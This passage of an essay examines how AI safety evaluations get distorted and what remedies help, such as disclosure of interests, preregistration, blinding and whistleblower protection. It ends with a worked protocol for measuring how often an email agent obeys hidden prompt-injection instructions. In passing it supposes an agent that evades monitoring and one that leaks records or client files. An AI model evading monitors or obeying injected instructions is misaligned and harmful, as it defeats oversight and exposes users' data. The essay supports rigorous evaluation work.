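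Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch evaluators at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. These are sensible precautions against theft, but the developer's staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator that can serve only one developer at a time will depend more on that developer's business.

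Some trade secrets are also evidence about safety. For example, if an agent learned to evade monitoring because of an unusual training method, a full explanation would help rivals copy the method. A government body could read the complete report and certify that a redaction protected a trade secret without hiding how serious the finding was. That body would need technical staff, good security and the developer's trust.

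### How much a clean report should reassure

An outside evaluation can do harm if it makes people more confident than the evidence allows. Suppose an AI system has a 30% chance of having a serious fault, and an evaluator with limited access would find and report such a fault 40% of the time. If the evaluator never raises false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault only to about 20%. If the developer could keep half of those findings out of the published report, a clean report would lower it only to about 26%. If the evaluator would find and publish 90% of serious faults, a clean report would lower it to about 4%.

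A hospital that reads "independently assessed" and treats the risk as negligible could be worse off than one that saw no assessment and ran its own tests. The assessment may also cover something the hospital doesn't need to know. OpenAI's agreements cover matters such as misbehaviour in one training run and the quality of its alignment tests. A buyer would not learn from these assessments how often the finished email agent sends a patient's records to a stranger.

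## Which reporting rules reduce distortion?

A developer could make a flattering report harder to write without changing anyone's pay. It could require the engineers who evaluate its models to disclose their shares and to settle on a test before seeing any results. It could also hide from them whose outputs they are grading, publish every run, and protect employees who report that a published figure is wrong.

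The evidence for these rules comes mostly from other fields. Researchers have tested disclosure in randomised experiments, but those experiments used coin jars and grids of dots. The evidence on registration compares published studies in medicine, psychology and economics, which were not randomly assigned to be registered. For AI, there are draft standards, a few examples of good practice and one experiment on a new kind of registration.

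### Declaring an interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, observe that disclosure appears in virtually every policy on conflicts of interest. Disclosure is meant to make people discount advice from an adviser with a conflict, but it can fail if she exaggerates more after disclosing or if they discount too little.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found both problems. In their first experiment, 147 students played advisers or estimators. Advisers examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw it for ten seconds from about three feet away. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers did too, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. Cain's dissertation gives the full results:

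| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion by $4.00, but the gap between the suggestion and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50. Estimators who knew about the conflict made larger errors than those who did not.

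The estimators' results are hard to interpret because people tended to guess too low, so inflated advice partly corrected their mistake. The jars held $18.16 on average, and with disclosure the average guess was almost exactly right, although individual guesses were further off. The advisers' results are clearer, because disclosure more than doubled how much they exaggerated relative to their own private estimates.

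Cain and his colleagues suggest that an adviser may exaggerate to offset the discount she expects, or because she feels less guilty about biased advice once she has given a warning. The estimators' weak response also fits an experiment in which 112 students estimated figures such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. A buyer who reads "blocks 98% of attacks" may likewise start from 98%, even if a footnote says that the tester owns shares.

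Disclosure works better when an adviser can avoid the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) told advisers how many dots in a large grid were filled, while their clients saw only a small corner of it. Advisers earned more if clients guessed too high. When advisers had no choice about this pay, their advice was 92 dots too high on average with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

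The researchers then let other advisers choose between the conflicted pay and pay for accuracy. The share who chose the conflicted pay fell from 63% to 33% when they would have to disclose it. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of clients who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, the share who chose the conflicted pay fell from 39% to 16%.

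Other experiments have found that disclosure can help even when advisers cannot avoid the conflict. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three. Koch and Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Church and Kuang found the same when clients could punish bad advice, and Sah found it when a professional norm put clients first. Cain and Banker object that many of these advisers knew roughly the right answer, so bad advice was plainly a lie. In real disputes, an adviser can usually say she believed her advice.

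Cain has an interest in this argument, since he helped run the experiments that found harm. The objection also needs refining, because Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact number of dots, and disclosure still backfired when the advisers could not refuse the conflict. Knowing the truth evidently did not restrain them when clients had no way to catch or punish a lie. Reputation may not be enough either, because Deck and Tracy report in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure can worsen advice even when advisers have reputations to protect.

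These results suggest that disclosure will reduce distortion more among outside evaluators than among a developer's own testers. An evaluator can turn down other business with the developer to avoid having to declare it. An engineer whose standard pay includes shares can't easily refuse them unless her employer offers cash instead. A note about her shares in the system card might even make her feel that she has done her duty to the reader. The note would be more useful for deciding whose results to recheck.

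### Registering the test before the result

An engineer who must declare her shares can still see several outcomes and then choose a favourable one to report. Registration is meant to prevent this by having her file a dated plan with someone outside the team before the test begins. The plan names the main outcome and how she will measure it, so a reader can compare it with the report.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements, funded by a US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 trials published later had been registered in advance, and only two (8%) found a significant benefit.

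One clue about the cause is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to promote their best result after seeing the data, nearly half of the trials could have reported success.

But this before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of registration. Among other changes, fewer new heart drugs were reaching approval. Several earlier trials also measured weight or blood pressure, whereas most later ones counted events such as heart attacks and deaths, which are usually harder to reduce. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out a switch from placebos to effective treatments as the comparison, because the share of trials using placebos hardly changed.

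Registered reports, a stricter form of registration, also keep the result from influencing the decision to publish, because a journal reviews the plan and accepts the study before anyone knows the result. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary studies. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary studies. Researchers choosing the format for riskier ideas could explain some of this gap, but an unbiased literature would be very unlikely to have a 96% success rate.

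Ordinary registration has a weaker record. In psychology, 193 registered studies were no less likely to report positive results than 193 similar unregistered ones. *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, by Brodeur and Cook, examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in economics for signs of p-hacking (trying different analyses until one gives a significant result). Registration alone made no meaningful difference, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. In the published version, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) add that many registrations lack the detail to constrain researchers. For example, "We will test the agent's resistance to hidden instructions" is too vague to limit how researchers run or score the test. A useful plan would specify the type of attack, the harness, the number of attempts,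 the marking rule and the pass mark.

Because an existing AI model can be tested in an afternoon, the engineer could also run ten versions of the test, pick the one with the best result and register it as her plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the procedure, then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. Their proposal is for researchers who use AI models to classify data, but the same problem arises when the model itself is being tested.

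Researchers tried 11 ways of prompting and configuring models on two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews written in 2020, before chatbots were widely available, came from an AI. When a setup produced a false result on one model, they tested it on another. The false result disappeared in about 73% of cases on both questions. They then registered the experiment and repeated it on a model released later, where six of seven misleading setups no longer produced false results. When all the models came from one provider, which is closer to a developer's situation, false results disappeared less often, though still in at least 50% of cases.

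The engineer could register her plan before the final version of the agent finishes training. The developer might then train the agent to pass that test, so the plan should describe the method for writing the attacks without revealing the attacks themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has launched a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

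Software can make later changes to a plan visible. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes locking the prompts, pass marks and marking scripts in a version-control system, which records every edit. This works only if outsiders can trust the file's date and history, so an independent registry should hold a copy. Even then, researchers could run the tests privately before locking the plan.

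A registered plan still needs to allow corrections, because otherwise its mistakes would stay in the study. For *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) registered a comparison of leading AI models, then realised that one set of questions did not measure sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. He added questions that did in a dated addendum, kept the old ones as a control and listed his other departures from the plan.

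### Hiding whose output it is

Even with a detailed plan, scorers have to use their judgement on some outputs. Blinding hides which model produced each output, so scorers can't tell which mark would help their employer. In the commission experiments, advisers gave less self-serving advice when they judged the evidence before learning which recommendation would pay them. Blinding gives scorers the same protection throughout marking.

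*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) reviewed 21 trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36% on average, measured by odds ratios. Most of these outcomes required judgement, as assessing a half-finished email does. Blinding would matter much less for an output that software can mark against a fixed answer.

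Gringras's study shows how blinding can work for AI. Software extracted and checked multiple-choice answers in 81% of cases. Another AI model judged the rest, after a program had removed signs of which model had answered and how it had been set up. Removing names may not be enough if each model has a recognisable style. A developer can check by asking scorers to guess which system wrote each output. The blinding has worked if their guesses are no better than chance, which with three systems means about a third are correct.

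Blinding scorers does not correct a biased scoring rule. Gringras found that identifying refusals by keyword, instead of with the AI judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. A developer that chooses between two such rules after seeing both sets of scores can make its system look better even if the scorers are fully blinded.

### Publishing every run

In the earlier example, publishing only the best of ten runs made a failure rate of 5% look like 3.5%. If the engineer publishes all ten, readers can combine them into one test of 5,000 emails, which gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

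She also has to account for incomplete runs. Suppose the agent fails on 25 of 500 emails and crashes on another 20. The failure rate is 5.2% if she leaves out the crashes and 9% if she counts them as failures. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. He explains why he excluded the other 2,696, most of which came from the wrong version of a model.

Publishing the raw outputs also helps people find honest mistakes. Gringras read responses next to their scores and found a programming error that had created a false gap of 48 percentage points on one test. Developers should inspect good results as carefully as bad ones and publish the figures from before and after each correction.

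An engineer who lists her own runs could leave some out. It is safer for the developer's system to log each run automatically and for an outsider to compare the log with records of computer use. Auditors may soon be able to do this. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly outside audits of their work on catastrophic risks, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. But an audit of catastrophic risks might never reach the test log of an email agent, and if the engineer rehearsed on a system outside the log, there would be nothing to compare.

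### AI reporting standards from 2025 and 2026

Several organisations have tried to specify what an AI test report should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Developers can satisfy some of its criteria with a general statement about a group of tests. This avoids repetition, but readers may not learn how the developer ran the specific test they care about.

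*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the checklist with three developers' reports from spring 2025. Those reports predate the checklist, so the comparison can identify gaps in them but can't show whether the checklist has improved reporting.

Government bodies have concentrated on evaluation methods. NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked for comments by the end of March 2026. NIST also warns, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, that common ways of reporting benchmarks can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately.

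The most detailed advice for outside evaluators is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from a group that includes the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. It asks evaluators to do four things that bear directly on bias:

- Define what the test measures before running it.
- Use the same marking criteria and graders for every model.
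- Record each change to the method, the reason for it and its effect on the results.
- Check automated marking against human judgement on a representative sample.

The network allows prompts and settings to vary between models, because a prompt that suits one may hide what another can do. That is reasonable, but it can lead to disputes like the one over harnesses in ARC-AGI-3. An evaluator who spends a week finding the best settings for one model and an hour on another can follow the rule and still favour the first.

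The guide also excludes attacks on a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it leaves problems specific to agents to other documents. A test of hidden instructions in email involves all three. The four practices above would still suit such a test, but a developer could not claim that the guide settles how to run it.

All of these documents are voluntary, and a developer can publish a report that meets a standard without disclosing another test it ran. Registration would help more with that. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), another reporting proposal, cites PREP-Eval, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues that combines registration with reporting for AI evaluations. Gringras calls registration "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

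### Employees who know the figure is wrong

Employees may be the only people who notice when a developer breaks its own plan. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the risks of speaking up. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information* (2024), they wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. They asked developers to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They wanted staff to remain free to go public until such a process existed.

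OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members. It also said it had to protect its technology from disclosures that could help malicious actors. An internal hotline helps when managers don't know about a false claim, but much less when they approved it.

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower laws are too narrow because they focus on illegal conduct, and many AI risks are not yet regulated. The gap is smaller for safety claims, since deceptive advertising is already illegal. But a system card that omits a harder set of attacks may break no law, and an employee who reports the omission might have no protection.

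California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of the gap. It protects staff who assess or manage critical safety risks at developers of the most advanced models. Developers may not punish them for telling managers or the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Staff can also report violations of the law itself, which bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. SB 53 would usually not protect someone who reported a false figure for an email agent that leaks invoices, though California's general whistleblower law might.

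US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees across the country who report AI security flaws, violations of federal law or serious dangers to the public. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

A reward gives an employee a reason to report misconduct, while protection from retaliation can at best leave her no worse off for doing so. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care and 14% elsewhere. Rewards are more often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills, and American law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money recovered. Health-care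 fraud may also be easier for staff to see, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Some AI employees could already qualify for whistleblower awards. The same law covers companies that knowingly make false claims to win government money. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. An employee could seek one of these awards if a false safety claim misled investors.

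Rewarding employees with a share of penalties would have done little in the consumer-protection cases, because Evolv, IntelliVision, Workado and Pieces paid no fines. Even a share of a large penalty may be less than an employee of a leading developer could lose by reporting. If she would forfeit $2 million in unvested shares, has a 25% chance of winning her case and would receive 20% of the penalty, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million for reporting to pay off on average. A fixed award or letting her shares keep vesting would suit her better, but either might attract weak complaints from people about to lose their jobs.

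### A protocol for the email agent

A developer could combine these rules in a single benchmark. Suppose it wants to claim that its email agent obeys fewer than 3% of new hidden instructions on the first attempt:

| Step | Route it blocks | Route it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the plan before the final version finishes training | Selective reporting, through a change of outcome or pass mark | Motivated reasoning when choosing an easy test |
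| 2. Have outsiders write the attacks and keep them secret | Selective reporting, through a choice of old attacks the agent already resists | Selection of people, if the developer picks lenient outsiders |
| 3. Log and publish every run | Selective reporting of the best run | Selective reporting, through rehearsals outside the log |
| 4. Fix the marking rule and blind the scorers | Motivated reasoning about borderline outputs | Motivated reasoning when writing the rule |
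| 5. Back-check a random sample, as in Gujarat | Deliberate misstatement of the marks | Deliberate misstatement, if the checker colludes |
| 6. Publish the registered result, with all departures and interests | Selective reporting of a convenient substitute | Deliberate misstatement by a salesperson in conversation |
| 7. Give staff a protected route to an outside body | Deliberate misstatement that only insiders can see | Selection of people, if critics leave before they report anything |

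The engineer first works out how many emails she needs. With 500, the agent can fail on at most eight if she is to be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3%. With 2,000, it can fail on up to 47, so a reasonably good agent is more likely to pass. She registers 2,000 emails, a pass mark of at most 47 failures, and a rule that any unsent draft containing a client's files counts as a failure. She also registers a second result, the failure rate when an attacker can make 50 attempts.

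The harness crashes after 300 emails on the first run. She repairs it and starts again with all 2,000. Both runs appear in the log, with a note about the repair.

The scorers receive the agent's outputs mixed with 4,000 from two rival products, with the product names removed. Marking all 6,000 takes 200 hours at two minutes each. The scorers find that the agent clearly obeyed 38 of the hidden instructions and responded to another 22 by leaving unsent drafts with files attached. Under the registered rule, all 60 are failures, so the failure rate is 3.0% and the agent does not pass. If the engineer had been free to decide how to count the drafts afterwards, she could have counted them as successes and reported a failure rate of 1.9%, and the agent would have passed.

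A second team then marks a random tenth of the outputs again. If someone had changed 30 of the 60 failures to successes, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one of the changed results (1 − 0.9^30). A single disagreement could be an honest difference of opinion, but it would be a reason to check the rest.

The developer publishes the figure as 60 failures in 2,000 first attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 3.8%, next to the result for 50 attempts. It also publishes the log and the testers' financial interests. The developer can't make the claim it hoped for on its website, but it can quote the figure there with the test conditions. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an outside body's finding should apply only to the version and conditions it assessed, and the same limit makes sense here. When the developer updates the agent, the engineer needs a new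 plan and a new set of attacks.
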